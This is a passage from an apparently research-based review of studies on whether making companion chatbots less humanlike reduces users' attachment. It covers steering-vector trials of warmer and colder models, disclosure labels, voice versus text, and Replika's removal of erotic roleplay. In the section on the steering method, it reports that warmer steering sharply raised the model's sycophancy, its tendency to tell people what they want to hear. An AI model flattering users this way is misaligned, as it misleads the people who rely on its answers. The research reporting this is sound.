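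People who scored high on empathic concern, the tendency to feel compassion for others in trouble, hesitated more, and this link was stronger when the toy had a story. A story of a few sentences therefore seems to have given compassionate people a reason to hold back, even though the toy had no face or voice and could not converse. But reluctance to smash something is very different from missing it, and people also hesitate to break things that belong to someone else.

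For chatbots, the result suggests that removing Maya's name from the screen might achieve less if the company's advertisements still described her as a loyal friend. It also raises the possibility that a company could weaken users' attachment by telling them the chatbot has no mind.

### Telling people that a chatbot is a machine

Laws that require chatbots to remind users that they are not human rest partly on the possibility that a message can change how much of a mind people perceive. Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*. They randomly assigned 470 Americans without specialist knowledge to watch no video or one of three videos, each under five minutes long. One explained that language models work by predicting the next word, another presented them as tools, and the third presented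 them as companions that could connect with people. All participants then rated the extent to which language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or feeling tired.

The companion video raised the average rating to 2.76 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.40 across the other groups. It increased belief both in emotional capacities (2.15 against 1.62) and in cognitive ones such as remembering (5.00 against 4.47). But the machine and tool videos did not lower these beliefs compared with watching nothing, probably because most people already doubted that language models feel anything. Without the companion video, the average rating for emotional capacities was only 1.62 on a scale that starts at 1.

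This is very different from the study by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, in which 75% of participants called GPT-4o conscious. Those participants came from ten countries and had just talked to a chatbot, while Chen and colleagues asked only Americans, who had not talked to one as part of the study. The questions also differed. If talking to a chatbot makes people more likely to see a mind in it, a reminder might have more effect during a chat than before it, but these two studies differ too much to show whether talking has that effect.

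In a second experiment with 604 people, Chen and colleagues tested whether the videos changed behaviour. Participants answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictitious AI system called Theta. They gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time, and which video they had watched made no significant difference. The machine video did make people warier when Theta contradicted itself. They agreed with 57% of its inconsistent answers, compared with an average of 62% across all groups. But people who rely on a chatbot for comfort rather than facts may not much care whether its answers are consistent.

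Banks and Li (2026) studied something closer to companionship in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*. They recruited 46 people at places such as fairs, shops and a museum, and had them read about a Replika companion called Jackie. Half read that Jackie's warmth came from a "deep mind and emotion", and the other half read that there was no mind or emotion behind it. Everyone then talked to the same Jackie for 15 minutes and rated how good a companion it could be.

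The description affected one of the two kinds of companionship that Banks and Li measured. People who had read that Jackie had a mind rated it higher on the potential for feeling in step and present together. The reported difference was 0.42 points on a seven-point scale, although the reported significance test (p = .04) implies a gap closer to 0.8. Even this group was sceptical about feeling in step with Jackie, and its average rating was below the middle of the scale. The description had no clear effect on whether people thought Jackie could inspire them or help them grow.

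This result fits the idea that perceived mind drives the bond, at least for the first kind of companionship. But the descriptions barely changed how much of a mind people saw. When Banks and Li coded people's first impressions, the two groups looked the same. Differences in perceived mind after the chat went in the expected direction but were not statistically significant. With 23 people in each group, the checks may have missed a real effect on perceived mind, or the difference in companionship may be a fluke. The study also had no group without a description, so it can't show whether affirming Jackie's mind made Jackie more appealing or denying it made Jackie less appealing.

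People who already thought AI could feel were more likely to see Jackie as someone to be in step with, while those who thought AI could plan and reason were more likely to think it could help them grow. Removing phrases like "I feel" may therefore weaken users' sense of being in step with a chatbot but not their sense that it can help them grow, because it would seem just as able to think. These are correlations in a very small sample, however, and loneliness made almost no difference, although the three-factor theory suggests it should matter.

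### The same chatbot labelled as a person or as a machine

Telling some people that the chatbot is human creates a stronger contrast. In one of the loneliness experiments, De Freitas and colleagues had people talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes, telling some that it was an AI and others that it was a person. Loneliness scores fell from 33.5 to 26.8 among the 54 people who knew it was an AI, and from 42.7 to 32.8 among the 32 who believed it was human. The standardised reductions were similar (0.25 and 0.30). Talking to an actual person had about the same effect, while watching YouTube did not significantly reduce loneliness and doing nothing increased it.

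The chatbot therefore still gave comfort when it was honestly labelled, but the experiment can't establish whether the label reduced that comfort slightly. Only 37% of those told that the chatbot was human believed it, and the researchers analysed only these people, who were lonelier to begin with. That undoes the random assignment, since people who believe such a story may differ from those who don't. The researchers also excluded about half of the 601 recruits, mostly for failing a confusing question about the procedure, although they report that the results held with these recruits included.

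A chatbot's label can affect people who don't believe it. In *Knowledge cues to human origins facilitate self-disclosure during interactions with chatbots*, Warren-Smith, Laban and colleagues (2025) had 22 adults talk to two chatbots that followed the same script. The researchers introduced one as "Chatbot D12" and the other as a human research assistant called "Sam". In *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, Dolan (2025) reports that most participants suspected both were chatbots. They still wrote more to Sam, found Sam more comforting and rated Sam as more able to act and feel.

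This fits the theory that people apply social rules out of habit, and it suggests that a disclaimer could leave much of a chatbot's appeal intact if the human name stays. But the researchers changed the name and the claim to be human together, so either could have caused the difference. People wrote less to D12 than to Sam, but they rated it as slightly friendlier and expressed stronger emotions to it. Laban told Dolan that the effects "aren't dramatic in magnitude", and with only 22 participants, some may not replicate.

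An experiment by Kleinert and colleagues (2026), cited by Banks and Li, suggests the label has a larger role. In emotionally engaging conversations, AI was better than humans at creating closeness, but only when it was labeled as human. Believing that someone is there may matter more for closeness than for relief from loneliness. A person can feel better after talking about a divorce with a chatbot labeled as AI, much as people do after writing in a diary, without feeling close to it.

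### What fifteen minutes leaves out

None of these experiments measured a bond in the strict sense. Relief from loneliness is related to the safe haven, and staying after a goodbye looks a little like seeking closeness, although people in that experiment stayed mainly out of curiosity or irritation. Nobody tested whether the chatbot gave people the confidence to explore, or took it away and asked whether they missed it, as Keefer's team did with mobile phones.

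Emotional dependence is even further from what the researchers measured. Someone could trust a chatbot with money, rate it a good companion and accept its answers without becoming emotionally dependent on it.

The experiments also mostly studied people who were not seeking a relationship with a chatbot. They talked to one because a researcher had asked them to, often for money, and only two of Banks and Li's 46 participants regularly used a companion chatbot. The participants' average response is therefore weak evidence about the small group who do want a relationship.

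It is also hard to predict how the effects would change over time. Humanlike cues might matter most at first, when someone is deciding whether to come back, and matter less once the chatbot remembers details about their life. A slightly warmer first chat could also make a second more likely, so that a small initial difference grows large over a month. Or users could tire of the emojis and follow-up questions and end up more attached to the plainer version. Researchers need to follow the same people for weeks to tell these possibilities apart, which is why Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues ran their trial of warmer and colder models for a month.

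## Month-long trials of warmer and colder chatbots

Three randomised trials have followed chatbot users for three or four weeks, long enough for some of the novelty to wear off and perhaps for a bond to start. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial, which is also the closest to the choice between Maya and the robot icon because participants used warmer or colder versions of one model. One of the other trials compared voice with text, and the other compared a companion app with word games.

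### How to turn warmth up and down

The model was Llama-3.1-70B, which its maker, Meta, lets anyone download and modify. Like other language models, it turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a stack of layers before choosing the next word. A steering vector is one more list of numbers, which researchers add to the activations at one layer. If h stands for the activations at that layer and v for the vector, the model carries on with

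h + λv

where λ is a multiplier that the researchers choose. At λ = 0 nothing changes. At +1 the model becomes relationship-seeking, meaning warm, personal and inclined to build a bond. At −1 the researchers are subtracting the vector, and the model becomes relationship-avoiding, meaning cool, formal and distant. The trial also used −0.5 and +0.5, which makes five versions.

To find v, the team had three language models write thousands of test cases, each with a warm and a cold reply to the same message. A warm reply might joke, express emotion, mention an experience the model supposedly had, or show interest in its relationship with the user. The team then trained v, leaving the rest of the model unchanged, so that adding it made the warm replies more likely and the cold ones less likely, and subtracting it did the reverse. The vector changed only what the model wrote, so the trial tests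 wording and social behaviour but can't show what a portrait or a voice adds.

Companies usually change a chatbot's tone by rewriting its instructions, as researchers did in some of the short experiments. But over a month, users' own requests can override those instructions. When Kirk and colleagues simulated users who asked for a less friendly manner, the warmth scores of models with written instructions fell by about 4 points on a ten-point scale, which would have erased the difference between groups. The steered model's score changed by less than 0.25 points. But the team ran this check at multipliers of −1.5 and +1.5, which are stronger than any that participants encountered.

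Moving the vector from −1.5 to +1.5 also increased the model's average score for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, from 36.9% to 88.6%. Scores for knowledge, reasoning and mathematics changed little between −1 and +1. Participants with a warm model therefore probably had a more sycophantic one too, so some of the apparent effect of warmth may be an effect of sycophancy.

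### Who talked to which version

The main trial had 2,026 participants, a census-representative sample of UK adults. A third had used AI for company or emotional support in the past year. Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% finished. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the five versions of the model, with or without access to their earlier chats, and to either emotional and personal topics or debates about UK policy.

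This gives 20 combinations with about 100 people in each, too few to say much about any one combination. The main comparison therefore pools the two warm versions and the two cold ones, with about 800 people in each group. It leaves out the unsteered model, whose manner users could change through conversation as easily as that of a model given written instructions.

In a separate study, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions again a month later. The researchers did not randomly assign people to one study or the other, so comparing the effects of one conversation with those of a month of conversations gives weaker evidence than comparisons within the main trial.

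### Tone and topic did different things

The table gives the main results in points on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Warm rather than cold model | Emotional rather than political topics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separation distress | +6.04 | +1.90 (not significant) |
| Perceived understanding | +10.34 | +3.52 |
| Reliance | +2.71 | +8.61 |
| Self-disclosure | +2.47 | +6.66 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.83 | +7.37 |
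| Seeing the AI as a friend rather than a tool | +14.48 | +5.72 |

Separation distress is the fourth classical marker of attachment, and the researchers measured it each week by asking people how sad they felt when the conversations ended. The six-point difference between warm and cold models is real but not large. At the end of the trial, the 44% of people who chose to say goodbye to their AI averaged 65.6 on this scale and the others averaged 35.9, so the whole group averaged about 49. A six-point gap around that average would mean roughly 52 with a warm model and 46 with a cold one. On this rough estimate, making the model cold removed about an eighth of the distress.

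Tone affected how people felt about the model more than how much they relied on it. For reliance, topic mattered about three times as much as tone. Someone who discusses a divorce with a cold chatbot may therefore rely on it more than someone who discusses tax policy with a warm one. This is a problem for de-anthropomorphised design, because a company can control its chatbot's tone much more easily than what users discuss with it.

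Part of the topic effect may come from the questions used to measure reliance, however, which covered wanting to discuss problems with the AI between sessions, acting on its advice and using its information. A debate about policy gives people fewer problems to bring back and less advice to act on, regardless of how they feel about the chatbot. But the gap also grew over the month, from 7.21 points in the first week to 10.06 in the fourth, and the questions alone would not explain that.

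Memory made surprisingly little difference, even though people noticed it. Of those whose model had access to earlier chats, 83.6% thought it was personalised, compared with 33.0% of the others. Memory moved people about 3 points towards seeing the AI as a friend, but had no effect on how likeable, engaging or helpful they found it, and little effect on most other outcomes. If users who lose a chatbot's warmth come to value its memory instead, as in the first form of relocation, four weeks of short chats were not enough to show it. A warm manner also made people think the model was personalised when it was not, so a company that switches off memory but keeps the warmth may not stop users feeling that the chatbot knows them.

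Differences between people were often larger than differences between versions. People who already used AI heavily scored 11.4 points higher on separation distress than people who had rarely or never used it, nearly twice the effect of warmth. The heavy users might have become attached to any version, or they might just give higher ratings. The researchers ran 104 tests of whether particular kinds of people responded more strongly to the combination of warmth and emotional topics, and none was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The results therefore don't support the three-factor theory's prediction that removing cues works least well for people who want company, although detecting such differences takes a much larger sample than detecting an average effect.

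A warm model lifted people's mood slightly more after each conversation than a cold one did (by 2.89 points), though this difference shrank over time. A month of using the warm model had no detectable effect on emotional or social health.

### Attachment peaked at moderate warmth

Attachment was highest at +0.5 and lower at +1. Kirk and colleagues fitted curves to the five doses and found the same shape for how engaging people thought the model was, how much they saw it as a friend and how much they wanted AI companionship in future. They compare this pattern to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people can feel at a robot that looks almost human. A chatbot that gushes, or describes a childhood it can't have had, may seem fake.

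If this is right, removing only some humanlike cues can increase attachment. Suppose Maya starts at +1, claiming experiences and declaring affection every few lines. A safety team cuts the most extravagant lines and leaves a pleasant, mildly personal chatbot at +0.5. An auditor would count fewer humanlike cues, but users would probably become more attached. To bring attachment below its starting level, the team would have to go well past +0.5, possibly until users start to complain that Maya has no personality.

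The effect of changing a product's warmth therefore depends on how warm it already is. The team scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that the median 2025 model had a multiplier of about 0.27, not far below the peak. Making an ordinary assistant of that generation colder should have reduced attachment, while making it warmer might have increased attachment at first. Nobody has placed Replika or other companion apps on this scale.

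The shape of the curve is less certain than the average difference between warm and cold. With only five doses tested, the true peak could lie anywhere between 0 and +1. It could also differ between audiences, because a sample of the general public includes many people who would never choose a companion app, and users of such apps may like a level of warmth that puts others off.

After a month, people with warm models were more likely to think that AI seems conscious (+11.01 points) and somewhat more likely to believe that it really is (+4.93). The belief that AI really is conscious rose in a straight line with warmth, even between +0.5 and +1, where attachment fell. This suggests that attachment doesn't simply follow how much mind people perceive, but the evidence is mixed because the impression that AI seems conscious did not follow a straight line. Both questions were also about AI in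 general, while the attachment questions were about the model each person had been using.

### Distress grew with the cold model too

Separation distress rose in every group, by an average of 1.92 points a week. It rose faster with warmer models, by an extra 0.61 points a week for each unit of λ. Even with the coldest version, it rose by about 1.3 points a week, assuming the straight-line relationship the researchers used.

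Most of the increase came in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access to the model. This is consistent with a bond that people notice only as it ends. But participants were also about to lose a paid daily routine, which may explain some of the sadness. The comparison between the warm and cold models is still valid, because participants were randomly assigned and everyone lost the routine, but it is unclear whether people became attached to the cold model at all.

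Ratings of how engaging people found the models are better evidence that they came to like the cold ones more. The warm models led by 11 points after the first session but by only 4 after the twentieth, because their ratings fell by 0.17 points a session while those of the cold models rose by 0.19. A fifteen-minute experiment would therefore have found a lead nearly three times as large as the one a month later. If both trends continued, the cold models would catch up after about 11 more sessions, or a little over two weeks. Nobody has tested that, and trends like these often flatten out.

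This could be the approval that people slowly develop for dependable things, as in Keefer's work on belongings, or it could just be familiarity. People rated the warm and cold models about equally helpful throughout, which may be why they had less reason to prefer one over the other after the charm had faded.

Perceived understanding fell by 1.70 points a week on average, and faster with the warmer models, while distress rose. Participants came to miss the chatbot more but feel less understood by it, whereas people would normally expect a growing friendship to make them feel better understood as well as miss the other person more.

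The researchers also measured behavior by telling participants at the end that the servers would shut down, then letting them either say goodbye to their AI or finish immediately. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra money. Across the main trial, 43.9% said goodbye, compared with 28.0% in the study with a single conversation. The 28% is a reasonable guess at how many people will say goodbye out of politeness or curiosity, and the extra 16 points may reflect something that builds up over a month.

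Warm and cold models did not differ significantly overall in how many people said goodbye, because many people said goodbye to the coldest version. Of those who did, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with between 2.0% and 3.5% for the other versions. The question asked how the goodbye had changed people's feelings towards the AI, so they may have felt snubbed by it rather than sad to lose it. About a fifth of the sample had that version, and if nearly half of those who finished said goodbye to it, the 15.8% is only about 25 people. Still, a companion product that suddenly responds impersonally to "I'm going to miss you" could hurt users at a bad moment, and a company could easily make an exception for farewells.

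### How many people wanted the chatbot more while liking it less

Because averages can hide a minority who respond badly, Kirk and colleagues fitted two trends to each person's answers. One was for how much the person liked the model, and the other was for separation distress, which the researchers treat as a sign of wanting it. Liking fell while wanting rose for 23.4% of people. The researchers call this pattern a signal of dependency, by analogy with addictions in which people crave something they no longer enjoy.

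They report that a warm model made the pattern more common, with an odds ratio of 1.32 and one additional case for every 20 people given a warm model instead of a cold one. They do not give the share of people who showed the pattern in each group, but readers can calculate the shares from these two numbers if both come from the same unadjusted comparison of warm with cold.

If 21% of people with a cold model showed the pattern, their odds were 0.21 divided by 0.79, or 0.266. Multiplying by 1.32 gives odds of 0.351 for people with a warm model, or a share of 0.351 divided by 1.351, which is 26%. The difference is 5 percentage points, or one person in 20, as reported. The overall figure of 23.4% rules out the equations' other solution, a starting share of about 74%. The same method works for the researchers' other comparisons.

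| Comparison | Odds ratio | One extra case for every | Lower share | Higher share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warm or cold model | 1.32 | 20 people | 21% | 26% |
| Emotional or political topics | 1.22 | 28 people | 22% | 25% |
| Warm model and emotional topics, or cold model and political topics | 1.63 | 12 people | 18% | 26% |

Most of the pattern appears with either kind of model. If 26% of people show it with a warm model and 21% with a cold one, giving everyone the cold model would prevent about one case in five. Warmth would account for the pattern in about one person in 20, but many more people would show it without warmth. Rounding in the published figures could move these shares by a percentage point or so, which wouldn't change the main finding.

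The pattern is a weak sign of dependence, however, because people could count as cases without showing impaired control or neglecting other people. It depends only on the direction of the two trends, so it would include someone whose sadness rose from 5 to 8 while their liking slipped slightly, but might miss someone who was very distressed at every session and no more so at the end. Chance ups and downs will put some people in each category even if their feelings never really change, and the last-week rise in distress would have pushed more people towards this one, so some of the 21% is probably noise. The difference between the groups is more trustworthy than either group's percentage.

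### How large a trial has to be

The other two trials mostly found no effects, and what that means depends on how large an effect they could have found. The usual formula for comparing two groups is

n = 15.7 × σ² / δ²

where n is the number of people in each group, δ is the difference to detect and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's scores spread around the average. The 15.7 comes from two conventions, a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect.

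A reasonable assumption for σ on the distress scale is 28 points. Kirk and colleagues estimated the effect of topic on distress with a margin of about 2.4 points either way, using roughly 1,000 people per topic, and a σ of about 28 would produce that margin.

| Effect to detect | People per group | Both groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 points | 342 | 684 |
| 3 points | 1,368 | 2,736 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. With about 800 in each group, the trial of warm and cold models could easily detect the 6-point effect on distress. A 3-point effect would have been harder to detect, so the 2.71-point effect on reliance is among the less secure results (p = 0.033), even though the researchers asked several questions and repeated them weekly, which gave them more information than the formula assumes.

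### Text, a neutral voice and an engaging voice

A voice is one of the strongest humanlike cues a product can have. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Seven of the researchers worked at MIT and four at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT.

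OpenAI's summary of the research described several differences between the groups: voice was associated with better well-being in brief use but worse outcomes in prolonged daily use, and personal conversations were associated with more loneliness but less emotional dependence. The later version of the paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, however, reports no significant effects of the experimental conditions on loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence or problematic use.

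The later version should replace the earlier one, because the researchers no longer report a significant result showing that voice protects people at first and harms them later. The evidence for that claim was always weak, because the researchers assigned people to voice or text but let them decide how long to talk. People who choose to talk with a voice for an hour a day may differ in many ways from those who stop after five minutes.

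The trial also does not establish that voice makes no difference. Dividing 981 people between three modes leaves 327 in each. With the spread assumed above, a comparison of two groups that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 6.1 points, roughly the effect that warmth had on separation distress. It would miss a 3-point effect about seven times in ten. If starting scores explained half the variation in final scores, adjusting for them would lower the detectable difference to about 4.3 points. The scales in the two trials differ, so this is only a rough guide, but Fang and colleagues could well have missed an effect half as large as that of warmth.

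If replacing an engaging voice with text sharply reduced emotional dependence, this trial would probably still have shown it. OpenAI also reports that the engaging voice led to no worse outcomes than the neutral voice or text, which counts against the idea that toning down a voice helps.

Averaged across messages, people who typed showed more signs of emotion than people who spoke, which designers might not expect. Written messages may simply be longer than spoken turns, with more room for feeling. Or people may find it easier to type something painful than to say it aloud, perhaps with someone else in the house. If so, removing a voice could make a chatbot less humanlike but its conversations more intimate, a form of relocation within one product.

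The clearest association in the trial was that people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever condition they were assigned to. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025), a companion paper that analysed 31,857 conversations from the trial, similarly links the heaviest use to markers of emotional dependence and to less socialising. Heavy use may cause dependence, people who are becoming dependent may use the chatbot more, or a bad month may lead to both. Guingrich and Graziano point out that the associations were small and that the trial had no group without a chatbot, so overall changes during the month may have had nothing to do with ChatGPT.

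### Replika against word games

Guingrich and Graziano did include such a group. They randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play New York Times word games, such as Wordle and Connections, for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. Participants sent time-stamped screenshots as proof. The 155 who finished averaged 6.6 days of participation a week, helped by bonuses for regular use.

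The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they thought the activity affected their relationships. With fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations, twice the effect of warmth on distress. The result is therefore some evidence that three weeks of Replika does not cause large harm, but very little evidence that it does not cause modest harm.

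The one difference was that, after one and two weeks, people using Replika reported a stronger wish for company than those playing word games (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale after the first week). The gap had disappeared by the end. Guingrich and Graziano describe this as a wish to connect with other people, but the questions were only about whether participants wanted someone to talk to, support or company, which a chatbot might have provided as well as a friend. The result could therefore mean that Replika made people want more contact with others or that it made them want more Replika.

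Four weeks after the trial, the researchers asked participants whether they had carried on, and 65 people in each group replied. In the word-game group, 40 (62%) had kept playing after the trial and 26 were still playing. In the Replika group, 14 (22%) had kept using the chatbot and six were still using it. By this measure, the word games were much more habit-forming than Replika, even though Replika, unlike the games, has a name and an avatar and talks about its feelings.

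People even attributed some mind to the word games, perhaps because a puzzle can feel like an opponent. But people can play Wordle out of habit without being attached to it. A new puzzle appears every day, takes a few minutes and gives people something to compare with friends, but few would grieve if a similar puzzle replaced it. The researchers did not measure separation distress in either group. The result shows that humanlike cues are not enough to keep most people using a product that a researcher picked for them. It also shows that ranking these two products by usage would have put them in the wrong order for anyone worried about emotional dependence.

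The six people still using Replika are more relevant to that worry. They are 9% of those who replied, though with so few people the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 19%. Paid volunteers have less reason to keep using the app than people who downloaded it because they were lonely. If even 5% of recruits form a lasting habit with a companion they didn't ask for, a trial of this size will include only a handful of them, and their experience will barely affect its averages.

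Guingrich and Graziano also describe two earlier studies that suggest attachment depends a lot on the chatbot's ability. Croes and Antheunis (2021) had 118 people talk to Mitsuku, an older social chatbot, seven times in three weeks. Participants liked it less over time and did not come to see it as a friend. Chandra and colleagues (2025) asked people to use ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi for emotional conversations over five weeks, and compared them with people who used AI as they normally would. Attachment rose among those having the emotional conversations, but dependence did not. Three of those four products are general-purpose assistants, so people may form some attachment to a fluent model even if it has few of a companion app's cues, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

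### Nobody tracked what users did elsewhere

None of these trials recorded whether people turned to other products. The main trial of warm and cold models had 21 sessions of up to ten minutes each, or at most three and a half hours in a month. Someone with the coldest version could have finished a session and then talked to a companion app for hours. The trial would have correctly recorded low attachment to the assigned model but missed any attachment to the app.

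Answers to the question about future plans are the closest substitute for a direct measure of relocation, and they point against it. If a cold chatbot leaves people looking for warmth elsewhere, its users should have ended the trials keener on AI companionship than users of a warm one. They were 5.83 points less keen. Kirk and colleagues suggest that warm models create demand for more of the same. But the question measured intentions, not downloads, and nobody in the trials lost a chatbot they knew, since everyone used the same version throughout. A company that replaced Maya with a robot icon would be taking her away from users who already know her.

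That is a large gap, because losing a familiar personality may hurt users in a way that starting with a cold chatbot does not. Researchers could fill it by giving all participants a warm chatbot for a month, then switching half of them to a cold one. With participants' consent, they could log every chatbot each person used over the next three months.

The researchers also didn't ask about one of the four markers of attachment, whether having the AI gave people the confidence to do other things. They did ask whether people felt sad when the conversations stopped and whether they wanted to bring their problems to the AI. A user who has a hard talk with a boss because the chatbot will be there afterwards would score high on reliance in these trials, and so would one who puts the talk off for another month to discuss it with the chatbot.

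## What surveys and product changes show about real users

In the month-long trials, researchers assigned each person an unfamiliar chatbot. Outside a trial, people choose a product, adapt it to their taste and sometimes lose it when the company changes it. Surveys can show which products people grow close to, and product changes can show how people react when they lose something they valued. Both are weaker evidence about causes because neither involves random assignment, but they include many people who are already attached to a chatbot.

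### Most AI company comes from general-purpose assistants

Before their main trial, Kirk and colleagues asked participants how they already used AI. A third had turned to it for company or emotional support in the past year, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Of that third, 68% used general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, and 5% used companion products. The odds of using AI this way fell by about 2% with each year of age, so a 60-year-old's odds were a little over half those of a 30-year-old. Heavy AI users were 11 times as likely as others to have turned to AI for company or support, which suggests that much of this use grows out of ordinary AI use.

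*Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) reports a similar split among 467 American and British adults who used AI for social purposes. Asked about their AI companion, 74.9% named a general-purpose model, 19.7% a companion app and 5.4% a chatbot built into a social platform.

Asking people for their main reason for using a chatbot misses some companionship use. In the survey behind *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), 11.8% of participants chose companionship as their main reason. Among those who chose something else and shared their chat histories, 47.8% had at least one companion-like conversation. One conversation is a low threshold, and people who agree to share their chats may be unusual. But *Digital Companionship* (2025), which compares users of ChatGPT and Replika, found that people moved easily between practical help and company on both products. Replika users had more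 positive views of AI than ChatGPT users, who were more cautious.

Some people form a relationship with an assistant without looking for one. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht et al., 2025) analysed 1,506 of the top-ranked posts in r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit group with more than 27,000 members. In 10.2% of the posts, the relationship had begun unintentionally, usually while the person was using AI for a practical task. In 6.5%, the person had sought a relationship. The other posts did not include this information. ChatGPT was the most common partner, appearing in 36.7% of posts, compared with 3.5% for Claude, 2.6% for Character.AI and 1.6% for Replika.

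These figures describe one group's most popular posts. Replika users have Reddit groups of their own, which could explain much of the gap between ChatGPT and Replika. Members also have a reason to stress that they weren't looking for love, because people accuse them of being desperate. A language model classified the posts, and its labels agreed only moderately with a second model's.

Posts in such groups also don't always show attachment. In *Me and My Bot*, Fabes (2026) examined 5,504 posts from eight AI companion communities. Only 45% were about the poster's own relationship with a bot, even though the search terms favoured the language of relationships.

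### Users who write the cues back in

Many users of assistants add the humanlike cues that a companion app would provide, so the popularity of assistants may not show that people can form a bond without those cues. One member of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI described a document listing her companion's mood, health, sleep and hunger. She could ask the companion to generate a random number for each, so that its personality varied from one chat to the next. Another member recommended a technique called "voice DNA": having the AI describe its own style, saving the description and reusing it whenever the companion's manner drifted.

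If a company removed Maya's name and warmth from the default settings, some users would restore them with their own instructions. The company could make the model resist such instructions, but that would also frustrate people who want a particular tone for a novel or a language lesson.

Knowing how the system works does not always weaken a user's feelings. One user regularly asked her AI companion about the code and probabilities behind its answers. She wrote that this kept her grounded and had only made her feelings "stronger, weirdly". This is one person's account, but it is hard to reconcile with the assumption that people bond with AI because they forget they are talking to software.

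Sahandi and Banks studied this more systematically, sorting their 467 participants into five groups, from people who treated the AI mainly as a useful object to people with an intimate bond. Practical motives and companionship went together, so people could value the AI as both a tool and a companion. Participants could also have a deep companionship with the AI without seeing it as able to feel. This counts against the view that people bond with an AI because they perceive a mind in it, though some may believe that their companion feels something and be unwilling to say so in a survey.

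### Why Replika users report closer bonds than ChatGPT users

Although more people seek company from assistants, Replika users report unusually close bonds. In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) surveyed 101 Replika users through Reddit groups. Participants rated their Replika, five kinds of human relationship, a brand and another app on support, satisfaction and closeness. They rated Replika above a close friend on all three. By contrast, the ChatGPT users De Freitas describes rated ChatGPT below every human relationship.

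Design may explain part of this gap. Replika has a persona that expresses care for the user, and subscribers can make it a friend, partner, spouse, sibling or mentor, an option ChatGPT doesn't offer.

But the two products also attract different people. The Replika users in the survey felt about as close to colleagues and acquaintances as to apps and brands, which the researchers say may mean they were more reclusive and focused on technology than average. They also came from Reddit groups about Replika, where people who had tried the app and lost interest would be rare. If these users had ChatGPT instead, many might make it a companion, as the members of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI did.

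Both explanations are probably partly right, and neither survey can show how much each contributes. Comparing Replika users with people who use ChatGPT for company would be more informative than comparing them with ChatGPT users in general, most of whom may want help with tasks such as writing an email.

A product with a weaker average bond can still have more attached users if more people use it. De Freitas and colleagues put Replika's active users at 2.5 million. If half of them were attached, that would be 1.25 million people. An assistant with 500 million users would have as many attached users if only one in 400 became attached. The half and the 500 million are invented for illustration. ChatGPT could similarly rank below every human relationship on average and still have a very large number of attached users.

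De Freitas and colleagues also tried to separate grief from ordinary annoyance. They asked 120 Replika users to imagine permanently losing various things. On a 100-point scale, participants expected to be about as disappointed at losing a favourite app (75.4) as at losing their Replika (74.9). But they expected to mourn Replika (64.0) more than any other technology they rated, compared with 46.6 for a favourite brand and 74.8 for a pet. Expecting to mourn fits separation distress, the fourth marker of attachment, better than a complaint about service does. But the losses were imagined, and Replika's chief executive helped post the survey in the company's official channels, where devoted users gather.

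### Replika without erotic roleplay

In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company behind the companion app Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that the app exposed minors to sexual content. The company then tightened its age checks and removed erotic roleplay for users worldwide. Many users experienced a loss when companions that had returned their advances began replying, "let's change the subject".

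This change removed a social behaviour but left most other humanlike cues in place. Yet *"Death" of a Chatbot* reports that users described their companions as "cold", "hollow" and "lobotomized".

To measure the reaction to the removal of roleplay, De Freitas and colleagues collected 12,793 posts from Replika groups on Reddit in January and February 2023 and used software to classify their emotions. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141. This exaggerates the change in mood, because people were posting about four times as much and positive posts also rose, from 24 a day to 60. The daily share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points. The share had fallen by 1 point over the same weeks of 2022, and it did not rise after a different Replika update in June 2023, so the removal of roleplay almost certainly caused the backlash.

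It is less clear how much of the backlash was grief. Sadness was the most common emotion after the update, but its differences from anger, fear and surprise were not statistically significant. Erotic roleplay was a paid feature, so users who had paid for it had reason to be angry even if they felt nothing for the chatbot. However, moderators took the distress seriously enough to post links to suicide prevention hotlines.

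The researchers report that the negativity lasted nearly a month, but it may have lasted longer, because their data end in February, less than four weeks after the change. On 24 March, the company let people who had joined before 1 February go back to the earlier version.

De Freitas and colleagues think users mourned because the companion no longer seemed like the same individual. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes a survey from shortly after the update, in which users who perceived a change of identity reported more mourning and worse mental health. This is a correlation, and people who are already upset may be quicker to say their companion has changed. However, research on how people judge identity supports their explanation. People tend to see someone as the same person if their morality and personality persist, and care less about surface traits.

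If that carries over to chatbots, Maya's users might tolerate a robot icon but feel that a colder Maya was someone else. De Freitas and colleagues expect a sudden change to a colder manner to cause the same kind of loss. Removing humanlike cues may therefore hurt existing users most when those cues are the ones that matter most to their bond with the chatbot.

### From GPT-4o to GPT-5

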